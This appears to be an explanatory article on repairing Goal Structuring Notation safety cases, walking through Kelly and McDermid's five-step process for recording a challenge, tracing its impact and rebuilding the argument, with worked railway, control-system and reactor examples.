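# The challenge, impact and recovery process for maintaining safety cases in Goal Structuring Notation

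## Safety cases and Goal Structuring Notation before 1999

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated setting. Companies that build or run railways, nuclear plants and military equipment write safety cases, usually to convince a regulator or a customer, and the argument has to stay true for as long as the system runs. Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), which began at the University of York in the early 1990s, shows such an argument as a diagram of linked claims, reasoning steps, evidence and context. In 1999, *A Systematic Approach to Safety Case Maintenance*, by Tim Kelly and John McDermid of the same university, set out a five-step process for repairing a GSN argument after a change or a new finding casts doubt on part of it.

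### What a safety case is and who must keep one

In *A Systematic Approach to Safety Case Management*, Kelly (2003) wrote that a safety case should argue clearly, thoroughly and defensibly for a system's safety in a particular context. He explained that absolute safety is unattainable, so the case has to convince someone that the system is safe enough against some notion of tolerable risk. The context matters because almost any system is dangerous if used wrongly, and he gave a house-brick as an example. He used "system" broadly, to include a network of pipes, a software configuration or a set of operating procedures.

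A safety case is also a document, often a very long one, and the document may not contain the argument. Kelly wrote that a company could have a report with "Safety Case" on the cover and still not have a safety case. He had reviewed a number of safety cases and often found many pages of evidence, such as fault trees (diagrams that trace a dangerous event back to combinations of component failures), with little explanation of how the evidence related to the safety objectives.

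In *Safety Cases*, Habli, Alexander and Hawkins trace the practice to the nuclear industry of the 1950s. It spread to other British industries because of accidents such as the 1988 disasters on Piper Alpha, a North Sea oil platform, and on the railway at Clapham. Both industries had safety standards at the time, but according to Kelly, the problem was that designers and operators had failed to show that they had considered safety systematically and thoroughly. Regulators had mostly relied on prescriptive codes, and companies claimed safety on the basis of meeting those codes. Safety cases required companies to make the argument for safety themselves.

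Under *The Railways (Safety Case) Regulations 1994*, for example, nobody in control of British railway infrastructure could let trains or stations use it until the Health and Safety Executive, the national safety regulator, had accepted a safety case. Train and station operators also needed safety cases, and the infrastructure controller normally had to accept a train operator's case at least 28 days before operations began. Once a case was accepted, the operator had to follow the procedures it described. From October 2006, *The Railways and Other Guided Transport Systems (Safety) Regulations 2006* instead required mainline train operators to maintain a safety management system and hold a safety certificate. Other industries still require safety cases. Sujan and Habli (2023), in *Changing the patient safety mindset*, name Britain, Norway, Australia and New Zealand as countries where operators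 of systems such as nuclear power plants and defence equipment must develop, review and maintain a safety case, and makers of health information technology for the NHS in England have had to submit one since 2013.

The benefits of safety cases are less certain. Habli and colleagues found little serious research on whether money spent on a safety case improves safety more than the same money spent on other safety work. They call the evidence poor but acknowledge that such studies are very hard to run.

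### The elements and links of GSN

The SCSC Assurance Case Working Group's *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard* (2021) currently defines the notation, which has six core elements. GSN users from industry and universities maintain the standard.

| Element | Symbol | What it holds |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | Rectangle | A claim, written as a full sentence |
| Strategy | Parallelogram | The reasoning step that breaks a goal into sub-goals |
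| Solution | Circle | A reference to an item of evidence |
| Context | Box with rounded ends | Information that fixes the scope or meaning of a goal or strategy |
| Assumption | Oval marked A | A statement that the author deliberately leaves unsupported |
| Justification | Oval marked J | The author's reason for a goal or strategy |

Kelly and McDermid also listed models, such as a schematic of the plant, as a separate element, but the 2021 core notation has no model element. Contexts, assumptions, justifications and models are all context elements. A safety argument drawn with these symbols is called a goal structure.

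Two kinds of link join the symbols. Kelly and McDermid called the main one SolvedBy, and it is called SupportedBy in the 2021 standard. It has a solid arrowhead and runs down the page from a goal to the sub-goal, strategy or solution that supports it. The other link, InContextOf, has a hollow arrowhead and usually runs sideways from a goal or strategy to a context element. An element may have several parents, but the links may not form a loop, since a goal would then support itself.

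When an author draws two sub-goals beneath a goal, the author asserts that if both are true, the goal is true. Under the 2021 standard, the same reading applies to two solutions beneath one goal, and two strategies beneath one goal are both necessary. The working group warns that using GSN does not establish the truth of an argument. The benefit is that a reader can see where to object.

Context needs more care because lower elements inherit it. A context attached to a goal applies to that goal and every sub-goal, strategy and solution beneath it, so the author need not draw it again. However, a sub-goal can then depend on a statement several levels above it with no line directly connecting them. Kelly and McDermid applied the rule to context elements generally. The 2021 standard keeps it for contexts and assumptions but excludes justifications, which apply only to the element they are attached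 to.

What exactly a goal inherits is less settled than the rule suggests. Graydon (2014), in *Towards a Clearer Understanding of Context*, found three ways to read a claim that a control system is acceptably safe when its context is a reference to the "control system definition". The author might be claiming that the system in operation matches the definition, identifying which system the argument is about, or pointing to a document where the reader can look up details. Graydon rejected the first reading because the community standard of the day barred authors from using context to support a claim. The other two each fitted some published examples but not others. Discussion with Kelly led him to consider that lower goals might inherit the understanding the context creates, not the document itself. The choice affects maintenance because, if the system drifts away from its written definition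 over the years, the argument contains a false claim on the first reading but only an outdated reference on the third.

### A first example: the control-system argument

Kelly and McDermid introduced GSN with a small argument for a computer-based control system. It is a teaching example, with placeholder references where a real case would cite documents. The outline below shows the argument, with context elements in square brackets.

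- **Goal:** The control system is safe.
  - **Goal:** The design eliminates or sufficiently mitigates all identified hazards. [Context: the hazards found by functional hazard analysis; the tolerability targets]
    - **Goal:** Hazard H1 cannot occur. **Solution:** formal verification.
    - **Goal:** Hazard H2 has a probability below 1 in a million per year. [Justification: this is the limit for catastrophic hazards] **Solution:** fault tree analysis.
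    - **Goal:** Hazard H3 has a probability below 1 in a thousand per year. **Solution:** fault tree analysis.
  - **Goal:** The developers built the software to an integrity level appropriate to the hazards. [Context: the same hazards; the integrity-level guidelines]
    - **Goal:** The primary protection system meets integrity level 4. **Solution:** evidence from the development process.
    - **Goal:** The secondary protection system meets integrity level 2. **Solution:** evidence from the development process.

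The argument has two legs. The hazard leg concerns the finished system. Functional hazard analysis examines what would happen if each of the system's functions failed, and the resulting list defines "all identified hazards". The tolerability targets define "sufficiently". The claim about H1 is absolute, and formal verification, a mathematical proof that a design meets its specification, supports it. H2 and H3 can happen, so the claims about them are numerical, and the engineers calculate the probabilities from fault trees. The limit for H2 is a thousand times stricter than the limit for H3, and Kelly and McDermid attached a justification only to the H2 limit.

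The software leg concerns how people built the system. Integrity levels grade the rigour of development, with level 4 the most demanding, and the evidence comes from sources such as audits of tools and tests. This kind of claim is indirect because careful development makes dangerous faults less likely but does not show that they are absent. In 2003, Kelly described arguments from process as weaker than arguments from the product but still useful alongside them.

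Both legs, and every goal and solution under them, depend on the same hazard list. Even the audit records for the secondary protection system depend on it, though they seem unrelated to hazard analysis. If the analysts missed a hazard, the three hazard claims could all be true while the goal above them, read as a claim about the system's real dangers, was false. The version of this argument in the community standard states the dependence as an explicit assumption that all hazards have been identified. The working group also uses its version to show how a drawing can prompt criticism. A reviewer could reasonably ask whether anyone has demonstrated that level 4 for the primary system and level 2 for the secondary are right for these hazards, and that discussion might lead to a demand for further justification.

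### The maintenance problem in the 1990s

Engineers normally write a safety case before the system first operates, so the first version rests on estimates of how equipment and people will behave. Kelly and McDermid concluded that the safety case will almost inevitably need revision, even if nobody alters the system or the rules, because operating experience will eventually show that some of these estimates were wrong.

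The 1994 railway regulations required anyone who had prepared a safety case to "revise its contents whenever it is appropriate" and to review it thoroughly at least every three years. If a revision would make the case materially different, the body that had accepted the original had to approve the revision first. The Ministry of Defence's *Requirements for Safety Related Software in Defence Equipment* (1997), known as Defence Standard 00-55, imposed a similar duty. In the passage that Kelly and McDermid quote, it tells engineers to check any amendment to the system's deployment against the assumptions and objectives in the safety case. Kelly and McDermid complained that standards of this kind offered little advice on how to find out what a given change has damaged in the safety case.

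That work was hard because of how people wrote safety cases. Wilson, Kelly and McDermid described 1990s practice in the aerospace, automotive, nuclear and rail industries in *Safety Case Development*. A typical safety case was one linear document that summarised results from many others, and without good software, only painstaking human review could keep the cross-references consistent. Calculations often omitted their formulae or simplifying assumptions, so someone had to work out the method again when an input changed. A few key people on the project kept much of the reasoning in their heads. Wilson and colleagues invariably had to annotate industrial safety cases and add their own cross-references to follow the argument, though they often found a convincing one in the end. They did not think most safety cases were flawed, and suspected that the greater danger was flaws introduced later,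 during maintenance.

Kelly and McDermid narrowed this to four difficulties, drawn from the published literature and discussions with safety engineers at Rolls-Royce, the aircraft-engine maker that funded the work.

The first difficulty is recognising that a change matters. A slight shift in a system's operational role or in operators' behaviour can seem harmless but still undermine the context on which the safety argument depends. The second is tracing the indirect impact. A change to one part of a safety case may require changes to other parts, which then require more, and Kelly and McDermid call this a ripple effect. Engineers must be able to see the dependencies to follow it, and these tended to be hard to see in prose.

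The remaining difficulties concern the written record. An engineer who faces a possible challenge can do nothing, rewrite the whole safety case, or do something in between, and later readers have no grounds for confidence in the choice unless the engineer records and justifies it. The original authors also often left out information that a maintainer needs, because they treated context as common knowledge and did not state their assumptions. Recognising the effect of a change therefore took, in Kelly and McDermid's phrase, "a significant amount of detective work". Together, these difficulties made the process informal and often subjective, and two engineers could examine the same change and reach different conclusions about what it affected.

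Kelly and McDermid give no figures for how common these difficulties were or how many engineers they consulted, and their account draws on only one company's experience. It agrees with what Wilson and colleagues saw across four industries, though Kelly and McDermid were Wilson's two co-authors. GSN clearly helps with some of the difficulties. Its links show dependencies, and its context symbols give authors a place to record what they would otherwise leave unstated. But a notation cannot detect changes in operators' habits or show an engineer how to respond to a change. Kelly and McDermid added a five-step process for this in 1999.

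### Trained models and retraining

Kelly and McDermid worked with engineered systems in which someone can usually name the part that has changed, such as a component, a procedure or a section of code. A trained model is a program whose behaviour depends mainly on its weights, a large set of numbers that no programmer chooses one by one. A training procedure runs the model on examples, measures how far its outputs fall from the desired ones, adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error, and repeats this many times. Retraining is any further training that changes the weights of a deployed model, including fine-tuning, in which developers continue training an existing model on a smaller and more specific set of examples. Retraining can shift most of the weights by small amounts without changing any of the surrounding code, and an individual weight seldom has a function that an engineer could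 name.

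## 1999–2001: How a challenge is recorded and its impact traced

Kelly and McDermid presented their process at the SAFECOMP computer safety conference in Toulouse in September 1999 and published a longer version in the journal *Reliability Engineering & System Safety* in 2001. The steps and rules are the same in both. The 2001 version adds definitions from configuration management, an example about train drivers and more detail on monitoring a system in service.

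The process begins with a challenge, meaning a change or finding that calls a requirement, an item of evidence or a context element into question. It has five steps, although the prose of both versions mentions six:

1. Recognise that something has challenged the safety case.
2. Mark the challenge on the goal structure.
3. Use the goal structure to trace what the challenge may have damaged.
4. Choose a repair.
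5. Rebuild the damaged part of the argument.

Steps 1 to 3 make up the damage phase, and steps 4 and 5 make up the recovery phase. Engineers may have to go through both phases several times for a single change, because repairing one part of the argument can damage another.

### The goal structure as a configuration

Configuration management is the practice of recording which parts make up a product, which version of each part is in use and how the parts fit together. An airline needs such records to know what an aircraft contains today, which may differ from what the factory delivered. Kelly and McDermid adapted a definition from an Open University course on project management, in which a configuration covers a system's hardware, software, firmware, services and supplies at one moment, along with the relationships between them. They defined the configuration of a safety case as "the totality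 and the inter-relationships of the requirements, argument, evidence and context" at one moment.

In GSN, the top goals state a safety case's requirements, the goals and strategies below them set out the argument, the solutions refer to the evidence, and the context elements record the context. The evidence supports the argument that the requirements are met, and all of this is valid only within that context. Kelly and McDermid call every element of the goal structure a configuration item and every SolvedBy or InContextOf link a configuration relationship.

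This gives a maintainer a list of the items that can change and a list of the relationships through which a change to one item can affect another. Because a configuration belongs to a particular date, engineers can also compare the argument before and after a change, element by element, but only if each element keeps the same name. According to the Safety-Critical Systems Club (SCSC) document *Goal Structuring Notation Standard Changes from Version 2 to Version 3* (2021), element identifiers were optional in GSN until that year and are now mandatory.

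The lists contain only what the author drew. If a claim depends on something that is not in the diagram, the dependency is missing from the configuration too, and the later steps cannot recover it.

### Step 1: Recognising a challenge

A safety argument connects requirements, evidence and context, all of which come from outside it. Kelly and McDermid call these the argument's "givens". The safety case author builds the case to fit the givens as they stand at the time, and a challenge arises when something in the world contradicts one of them.

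Requirements often change after accidents. Kelly and McDermid's example is a civil aviation rule about thrust reversers, which redirect an engine's thrust forwards to slow an aircraft after landing. By their account, regulators added the rule after a thrust reverser deployed in flight on a Lauda Air aircraft. A manufacturer not involved in the accident might have changed nothing about its engines, and its test results would still be valid, but a safety case written under the old rules might have no claim that addresses the new one.

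Context can change because the owner's plans change. The operators of Britain's Magnox nuclear reactors wanted to run them for longer than originally intended. A safety argument for such a plant assumes some operating lifetime, and an analysis of wear over that lifetime may not cover the years afterwards. Kelly and McDermid also treat design information as context, so a modification to the system itself is a change of context too. Engineers might modify a design to correct a fault, improve it, adapt it to a new use or replace obsolete technology.

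Evidence often comes into question through ordinary use. For example, a safety case might include an estimate of how often a component will fail in a certain way, and engineers might later learn from service records that the rate is different, although the component itself has not changed.

In 2001, Kelly and McDermid added an example that is harder to spot. As they describe it, British trains had a warning system that sounded a buzzer when a train passed a signal at danger. The safety argument assumed, perhaps without stating it, that drivers would notice the buzzer and act on it. Over time, a driver who hears the buzzer more often than necessary may learn to cancel it by instinct, without acting on the warning. The assumption is then false, even though the buzzer still works and neither the train's design nor the rules have changed.

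To find such challenges, Kelly and McDermid recommend that operators routinely collect data while the system is in service, and they cite standards that already required this. The Health and Safety Executive's safety assessment principles for nuclear plants required operators to include any inspection or testing that the safety case relied on in a maintenance schedule. Defence Standard 00-55 required contractors to run a documented system for reporting, investigating and correcting incidents that might affect safety.

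Reporting systems of this kind suit the component that fails too often, because each failure produces a record. They suit the train drivers much less well, because a driver who cancels the buzzer without consequence has probably caused no incident to report. The operator would instead need to log how quickly drivers cancel the buzzer or watch them at work. Kelly and McDermid admit that recognition "can be extremely difficult". Their first step lists where to look and which records to keep, but includes no method for noticing a change that nobody reports.

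### Whether a flaw in the reasoning has a way in

The configuration consists of requirements, evidence, context and argument. Kelly and McDermid state that engineers will always express a challenge as a challenge to one of the first three.

The control-system argument shows why this is a problem. One of its claims is that the primary protection system meets integrity level 4, and audits of the development process support this claim. Suppose an experienced engineer comes to believe that these audits are a poor guide to whether the software contains dangerous faults. The engineer objects to the step from "the developers followed a rigorous process" to "the software is good enough for these hazards", which is not one of the givens. The evidence is still sound, because the audits accurately record what the auditors found, and neither the integrity-level guidelines nor the requirement that the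 system be safe has changed.

Kelly and McDermid may have left the argument out because they thought of challenges as changes in the outside world, and an argument does not change by itself. But they do accept flaws in the evidence that were there from the beginning. In their reactor example, the challenge is an old fault in a software tool, discovered after the regulator has accepted the case. A bad inference discovered late is the same kind of finding.

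An engineer can partly work around the restriction. If the author has drawn a justification for the doubtful step, the engineer can challenge that justification as a context element, although the control-system argument has none there. Their convention for marking challenges covers links as well as elements, and their rules for tracing damage work from any goal or strategy. The restriction therefore applies only to where a challenge may start, and an engineer who ignored it and began from a faulty strategy could follow the rest of the process without difficulty.

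The notation now allows this openly. Under SCSC's *GSN Community Standard* (2021), a reviewer can challenge any element or link by drawing a dashed arrow to it from counter-evidence or a counter-claim. A counter-claim needs its own supporting argument before the challenge is complete, and another reviewer can challenge the challenge in turn. SCSC also warns that it is easy to challenge a valid solution when the real problem is what the author inferred from it, a mistake that the 1999 restriction would encourage. The effect on the rest of the argument then becomes unclear. The working group's notes on the new notation refer to criticism of bias in safety cases by Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official review of the 2006 loss of a British military Nimrod aircraft.

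### Step 2: Marking the challenge

After identifying a challenge, engineers express it in terms of the goal structure. They check the elements at the edges of the diagram (top goals, solutions and context) to find what the challenge contradicts, and put a cross over it. The cross means that the element is in doubt. In the 2021 notation, a cross means that a challenge has succeeded and the element is defeated, so a cross can mean different things depending on the diagram's date.

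Kelly and McDermid sketch one example for each given:

| Given | Goal or strategy | Element with the cross | What might cause the challenge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence | The probability of Hazard X is 1 in 100,000 per operating hour | Solution: fault tree for Hazard X | Service data contradict the probabilities in the tree, or failures that it treats as independent turn out to be linked |
| Requirement | Argument over all applicable safety assessment principles | Context: the Health and Safety Executive's principles for nuclear plants | The regulator revises the principles or adds to them |
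| Context | The aircraft is safe to operate within defined limits | Context: the aircraft's operating limits | Someone operates the aircraft outside the limits |

In the requirement example, the cross is on a context element beside a strategy, which is slightly surprising because Kelly and McDermid said that the top goals represent the requirements. The placement is sensible because the strategy has one claim for each principle, and a new principle would have no claim to cross out. Only the reference to the principles has changed in the diagram. The thrust-reverser rule would work in the same way if the safety case referred to the airworthiness requirements.

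The train drivers are a harder case if the author never wrote down the assumption that they respond to the buzzer. There would be no assumption in the diagram to mark with a cross, so an engineer would have to add it before challenging it. Kelly and McDermid do not discuss this situation.

Choosing where to put the cross also takes judgement. A pump might fail more often in service than the fault tree predicted. If the failure data were wrong, the cross belongs on the fault tree. If the pump fails because the plant runs hotter than the designers assumed, the cross belongs on the context element for the operating environment. The choice affects the next step because challenges to context spread differently from challenges to evidence.

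### Step 3: The propagation rules

Kelly and McDermid give one rule for goals, strategies and solutions, and another for context elements.

A change to a goal, strategy or solution challenges three kinds of relationship:

- its role as support for each goal or strategy above it, if there is one;
- its role as the objective of the elements below it, if there are any;
- its relationship to its own context elements.

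A change to a context element challenges two groups of elements:

- every goal, strategy or solution that introduces the context element through an InContextOf link;
- every goal, strategy or solution that inherits it, which means everything below the elements in the first group.

When a context change challenges a goal, strategy or solution, the rule for goals, strategies and solutions then applies to that element as well.

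The upward part of the rule is the most obvious, since a goal that loses its evidence may no longer be justified. The downward part matters when someone changes what a goal claims. In the control-system argument, the limit for hazard H3 is 1 in a thousand per year. If a regulator reclassified H3 as catastrophic, the limit would become 1 in a million, and a fault tree showing a probability of 1 in 10,000 would no longer be enough, even though nothing was wrong with it. The sideways part matters when a new claim no longer fits its context. For example, an airline that extended a safety claim to a higher altitude would need to check whether the operating limits beside the claim included that altitude.

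Kelly and McDermid do not write the rules out as a procedure, but they can be followed as one:

1. Put every element that has a cross on a list.
2. Take an element off the list. If it is a goal, strategy or solution, look at the elements directly above it, the elements directly below it and its own context elements.
3. If it is a context element, look at everything that introduces it and every goal, strategy and solution below.
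4. Decide whether each of these elements has suffered damage. If it has, or if the answer is unclear, add it to the list. If it has not, write down why and go no further in that direction.
5. Repeat until the list is empty or you know enough to choose a repair.

The fourth instruction fills a small gap in the original wording. The rule for goals, strategies and solutions is to challenge relationships, but Kelly and McDermid do not say explicitly when a doubtful relationship puts the element at the other end in doubt. Their examples show that it can, since damage to one claim spreads to the next.

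### The failure-analysis chain

Kelly and McDermid illustrate step 3 with a simple chain of four goals and one solution. The solution is a failure modes and effects analysis, in which engineers list how each component can fail, how often it is likely to fail and what would happen as a result.

- **Goal:** The system is acceptably safe.
  - **Goal:** The probability of failure on demand is below 1 in 1,000 per year.
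    - **Goal:** The estimated probability of system failure, from fault tree analysis, is 1.3 in 10,000 per year.
      - **Goal:** Component reliability agrees with the fault tree estimates.
        - **Solution:** Failure modes and effects analysis of the components.

When operating experience contradicts the analysis at the bottom of the argument, the claim about component reliability loses its support. The fault tree estimate relied on that claim, so it fails too, and there is no longer a sound argument that the system meets its target. The claim that the system is acceptably safe then fails. Kelly and McDermid call this chain an impact path, and engineers record it because it helps them choose a repair.

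In this account, every claim fails in turn, but whether that would happen depends on the numbers. The target's wording mixes a probability per demand with a probability per year, so I treat both figures here as yearly. The target is about 7.7 times higher than the estimate. If one component accounts for nearly all of the system's failures, the estimate rises in proportion to that component's failure rate. Doubling that rate would then raise the estimate to 2.6 in 10,000. The goal that gives the figure as 1.3 in 10,000 would be false, but the system would still meet its target, so no further claims would fail. The component would have to fail about eight times as often as expected for the system to miss its target.

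The result changes if the system has two identical components and fails only when both do. If they fail independently, the estimate rises with the square of the component failure rate. Doubling the rate multiplies the estimate by four, to 5.2 in 10,000, which is still acceptable. Tripling it multiplies the estimate by nine, to about 1.2 in 1,000, and the system misses its target.

The goal structure looks the same in all of these cases, and the impact path goes through the same four goals. An engineer needs the fault tree to find out where the impact stops.

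### Potential and actual impact

Kelly and McDermid therefore separate potential impact, which is everything the propagation rules flag as possibly damaged, from actual impact, which is the part an engineer confirms. They describe the rules as deliberately pessimistic and expect the engineer to examine each flagged element, then either investigate it further or dismiss the change as benign. The engineer can stop tracing once there is enough information to choose a repair. Later tools kept this division. According to *Assurance Case Maintenance*, a help page from the German research institute fortiss, the institute's ExplicitCase software colours the potentially affected elements and an engineer must then review them.

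Investigating an undamaged claim loses the team some time, but wrongly dismissing a damaged one is more serious because nobody then looks at the claims beyond it. In the failure-analysis chain, an engineer who decided too quickly that the new service data did not affect component reliability would never go on to check the system's target.

For this reason, Kelly and McDermid recommend writing a justification on the goal structure wherever an engineer decides there is no impact. Someone who reads the argument years later can then see which elements the team changed and which it considered and left alone. The written record does not make the decisions more reliable, and Kelly and McDermid report no trial in which two engineers applied the rules independently and compared results.

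### How far the rules reach without an engineer

Kelly and McDermid call the rules pessimistic but do not say how pessimistic. A small invented argument about a railway level crossing is enough to show the degree. It has three goals, two solutions and three context elements.

- **G1:** The level crossing is acceptably safe. [C1: survey of road and rail traffic]
  - **G2:** The barrier is down whenever a train arrives. [A1: assumption that no train exceeds 100 km/h]
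    - **Sn1:** Test log for the track sensor.
  - **G3:** The barrier does not trap vehicles on the track. [C2: definition of vehicle types]
    - **Sn2:** Video survey of the crossing.

Suppose the test log, Sn1, turns out to be from a different model of sensor. An engineer puts a cross on Sn1, and someone then applies the rules mechanically, treating every flagged element as damaged without checking whether it is.

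| Round | Newly flagged elements | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Start | Sn1 | The engineer's cross |
| 1 | G2 | Sn1 supports it |
| 2 | G1, A1 | G2 supports G1, and A1 is context for G2 |
| 3 | G3, C1 | G3 is below G1, and C1 is context for G1 |
| 4 | Sn2, C2 | Sn2 is below G3, and C2 is context for G3 |

After four rounds, all eight elements are suspect, including the definition of vehicle types, which is unrelated to the track sensor.

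The same thing happens in any goal structure. Under the rules, a challenge can pass in both directions between a parent and its child, and between a goal and its context. Since a chain of links connects every element to the top goal, the potential impact of any challenge, taken literally, is the whole argument.

That seems much broader than Kelly and McDermid intended. In their two worked examples, the failure-analysis chain and the reactor, damage spreads only upwards, and their description of the last step of the process says that it spreads "bottom-up". The difficulty seems to come from their using the word "change" for two different events. Someone may reword a goal so that it claims more or less, or the goal may keep its wording but lose some of its support. Rewording can affect the elements below, because they now have to support a different claim. Loss of support cannot affect them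 in the same way. For example, finding a mistake in the sensor log does not make the video survey of the crossing any worse.

If a loss of support spreads only upwards, the cross on Sn1 flags just G2 and G1, which is close to what a sensible engineer would check. Little is lost by this restriction, because if the engineer later rewords G2 as part of a repair, the process treats the repair as a new change and applies the downward rule. However, the sideways part of the rule still has some use. If the sensor log is fine but the barrier comes down late in service, the cause may be that trains go faster than A1 assumes, and an engineer who looked only upwards might not think of this.

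The order in which the rules flag elements also helps the engineer. G2 is flagged in the first round and the vehicle definition in the last, and an engineer who works outwards from the challenge will usually find the real damage early. But a mechanical trace does not show when to stop. Kelly and McDermid wanted a repeatable analysis, and any two people who apply the rules mechanically will get the same full list of flagged elements. Shortening that list still depends on the engineer's knowledge of the system.

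### A challenge to context near the top

Challenges to context reach further than challenges to evidence, even when an engineer reads the rules narrowly. Suppose the traffic survey, C1, is out of date because a new housing estate has brought more cars to the crossing. C1 belongs to the top goal, and every lower element inherits it. The context rule therefore flags all three goals and both solutions in a single round, regardless of how damage spreads between goals.

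A challenge to the hazard list in the control-system argument is more serious. It flags both legs and everything beneath them, as well as the top goal, which the legs support. If engineers discover a new hazard, every claim in the argument is therefore potentially affected.

The actual impact is probably much smaller. The formal verification still shows that hazard H1 cannot occur, and the fault trees for H2 and H3 are unaffected if the new hazard has different causes. The new hazard has no sub-goal of its own, which damages the claim that the design deals with all identified hazards. The engineers would also need to check whether the integrity levels are still high enough. If the secondary protection system were the main defence against the new hazard, level 2 might be too low. The broad flag is useful because it prompts the engineer to look at the software leg too.

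This breadth can also create unnecessary work. In the nuclear example from step 2, the regulator's principles are context for a strategy with one claim per principle. If the regulator revises a single principle, the rule flags every claim below the strategy, and someone has to dismiss those that concern the other principles. An author can reduce this work by attaching context lower down or by referring to one section of a document at a time. But if the author attaches the context too low, the rule misses claims that depend on it.

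In SCSC's 2021 standard, justifications no longer apply to lower elements, which slightly changes how far a challenge spreads. In the control-system argument, a challenge to the justification for the H2 limit would put both the H2 claim and its fault tree in question under the 1999 rule for context. Under the 2021 standard, only the claim is directly in question, and the fault tree comes into question only if the engineer then changes the limit.

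### Dependencies outside the drawing

Even a pessimistic trace can miss damage that follows a route outside the goal structure. Kelly and McDermid acknowledge two problems of this kind.

The rules trace a challenge through the goal structure, but the regulator normally reads the safety case document, and the two may not match. If the document contains a claim that the goal structure leaves out, tracing will not flag it. Kelly and McDermid suggest labelling each goal with the section of the document that contains the claim, so that engineers can find the text to revise.

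The other concerns dependencies between pieces of evidence. Component failure rates from a failure modes and effects analysis often go straight into a fault tree, so an error in the analysis makes the fault tree wrong too. GSN has no link from one solution to another. In the failure-analysis chain, the author expressed this dependency as a goal, the claim that component reliability agrees with the fault tree estimates. The rules could then be used to trace it, but authors do not always add such a goal.

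Suppose the control-system argument has separate fault trees for H2 and H3, and both use the failure rate of the same power supply. Service records then show that the power supply fails more often than expected. An engineer who knows about the H2 tree puts a cross on it and traces the impact upwards to the H2 claim, the hazard leg and the top goal. The H3 claim is on a different branch, so it stays unchallenged, although it rests on an outdated figure. A mechanical trace would flag H3 along with everything else, but it would not point to the shared power supply.

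Kelly and McDermid therefore tell engineers to work out how pieces of evidence affect one another before using the goal structure. To record these dependencies, they recommend an additional model, such as the data model they published with Wilson in 1997. In the power-supply example, an engineer with such a record would put a cross on both fault trees before tracing the impact.

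## 1999–2001: How the argument is repaired, with a reactor example

After step 3, an engineer knows which claims a challenge has damaged, or at least enough to consider a repair. Kelly and McDermid call steps 4 and 5 recovery, which means returning the argument to a "correct, consistent and complete" state.

### Step 4: Choosing a repair

Kelly and McDermid give the engineer three questions to consider:

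- Can we change the requirements, for example by weakening them, so that the argument still holds?
- Can we change the context, perhaps by restricting it, so that the argument still holds?
- Can we find or create more evidence, so that the argument still holds?

One goal in the level-crossing argument was that the barrier is down whenever a train arrives, assuming that no train exceeds 100 km/h. Suppose the track sensor is 1 km from the crossing, and engineers discover that the barrier takes 40 seconds to come down. A train at 100 km/h covers the kilometre in 36 seconds, so the goal is false.

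The engineers could weaken the goal to "the barrier is down for nearly every train", but the goal above it, that the crossing is acceptably safe, would probably then fail. They could restrict the context by lowering the assumed maximum speed to 80 km/h, which gives the barrier 45 seconds. Or they could look for new evidence. A survey might show that the sensor is 1.2 km away, in which case a train at 100 km/h takes 43 seconds to arrive.

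The speed restriction works only if the railway also makes its trains slow down. The engineer changes one number in an assumption on the diagram, and the argument looks repaired even if no one has told the drivers. Weakening a requirement is also difficult, because the top requirements usually come from a regulator or a customer, and an engineer cannot relax them alone.

Kelly and McDermid clearly expect engineers to change the system, although none of the three questions is about this. If the claim that no single failure can cause a hazard no longer holds, they suggest adding redundancy to the design. They count design information as context, so a redesign perhaps belongs under the question about context. They also point out that safety may be only one factor in the choice, along with others such as availability and the system's lifetime cost.

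The impact path from step 3 helps with the choice but does not settle it. Kelly and McDermid conclude from the path in the failure-analysis chain that the system needs more reliable components. That may be right, but if the failure rate of one dominant component had only doubled, the system would still meet its target. The engineers could then keep the component, update the fault tree and restate the estimate as 2.6 in 10,000.

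The engineer also has to decide how much of the argument to rebuild and when. Kelly and McDermid mention four choices in their reactor example:

- **Accept the damage.** Leave the damaged branch as it is and rely on the rest of the argument.
- **Batch the repair.** Wait and repair the damage later.
- **Replace like for like.** Reinstate the same form of argument with new evidence.
- **Prune and rebuild.** Remove the damaged branch and support the goal above it in a completely different way.

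### Step 5: Rebuilding from the top

Engineers trace damage upwards because a claim depends on the support below it. Kelly and McDermid tell them to start repairs at the highest damaged claim and work down until the argument connects to the available evidence again.

Each claim determines what the claims below it have to show, so an engineer who started from the evidence might spend weeks restoring a figure that the new argument does not need. In the level-crossing example, measuring precisely how the barrier performs with trains at 100 km/h would be a waste if the railway is about to limit them to 80 km/h.

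In the failure-analysis chain, the engineer would work from the top down, first keeping the claim that the system is acceptably safe. The target below it could also stay, but the estimate of 1.3 in 10,000 would change to 2.6 in 10,000. The next claim, that component reliability agrees with the fault tree, could keep its wording because the engineer has updated the tree. Finally, the engineer would replace the old failure analysis with one based on the service data.

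At each level, the engineer checks whether the claim needs rewording before moving to the level below. A claim can therefore keep its wording even when all the evidence beneath it is replaced.

### When a repair becomes a challenge

A design change can fix one branch of the argument but undermine evidence in another. Kelly and McDermid therefore tell engineers to assess a repair the same way as the original challenge, by returning to step 2 and looking for elements the repair contradicts.

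They do not say what ends these rounds of damage and repair. In practice, the process ends when the engineers examine a repair and find that it damages nothing else. As a simplification, suppose each repair damages *r* other parts of the argument on average, and each of those needs its own repair. The expected total number of repairs is then 1 + *r* + *r*² + …, which equals 1/(1 − *r*) if *r* is less than 1. Engineers can expect two repairs if *r* is 0.5 and ten if it is 0.9. If *r* is 1 or more, the expected total has no limit.

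Engineers can keep *r* low by choosing repairs that do not change the system. Repeating an analysis seldom affects much else, whereas adding a component can change the system's weight, power use and failure modes. Spare capacity in the argument also helps, because every claim may then remain true despite a small side effect.

However, some repairs can go back and forth without ever satisfying every claim. Suppose engineers add self-checks to a program so that it detects more of its own faults, but the checks make it respond too slowly. If they remove some of the checks, the claim about detecting faults fails again. If no version of the program can meet both claims, the engineers have to weaken a requirement, redesign the system more deeply or stop claiming that it is safe. Kelly and McDermid do not list the last option.

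### The reactor trip system

Kelly and McDermid demonstrate the whole process on the safety argument for a nuclear reactor's trip system, which shuts the reactor down automatically in dangerous conditions. They adapted the example from a 1998 manual by Adelard, a British safety consultancy. They use the part about how quickly the system responds, and the outline below omits some of the supporting references.

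- **Response goal:** The maximum response time is less than 5 seconds.
  - **Design goal:** The design is simple, so the worst-case response time has a limit, and timing tests or code analysis can readily find it.
  - **Analysis goal:** The worst-case response time is 2.7 seconds. [Assumptions: the instruction times are correct; the times for converting input signals and producing outputs are correct]
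    - **Goal:** Engineers used static analysis to find the slowest path through the code. **Solution:** timing analysis results.
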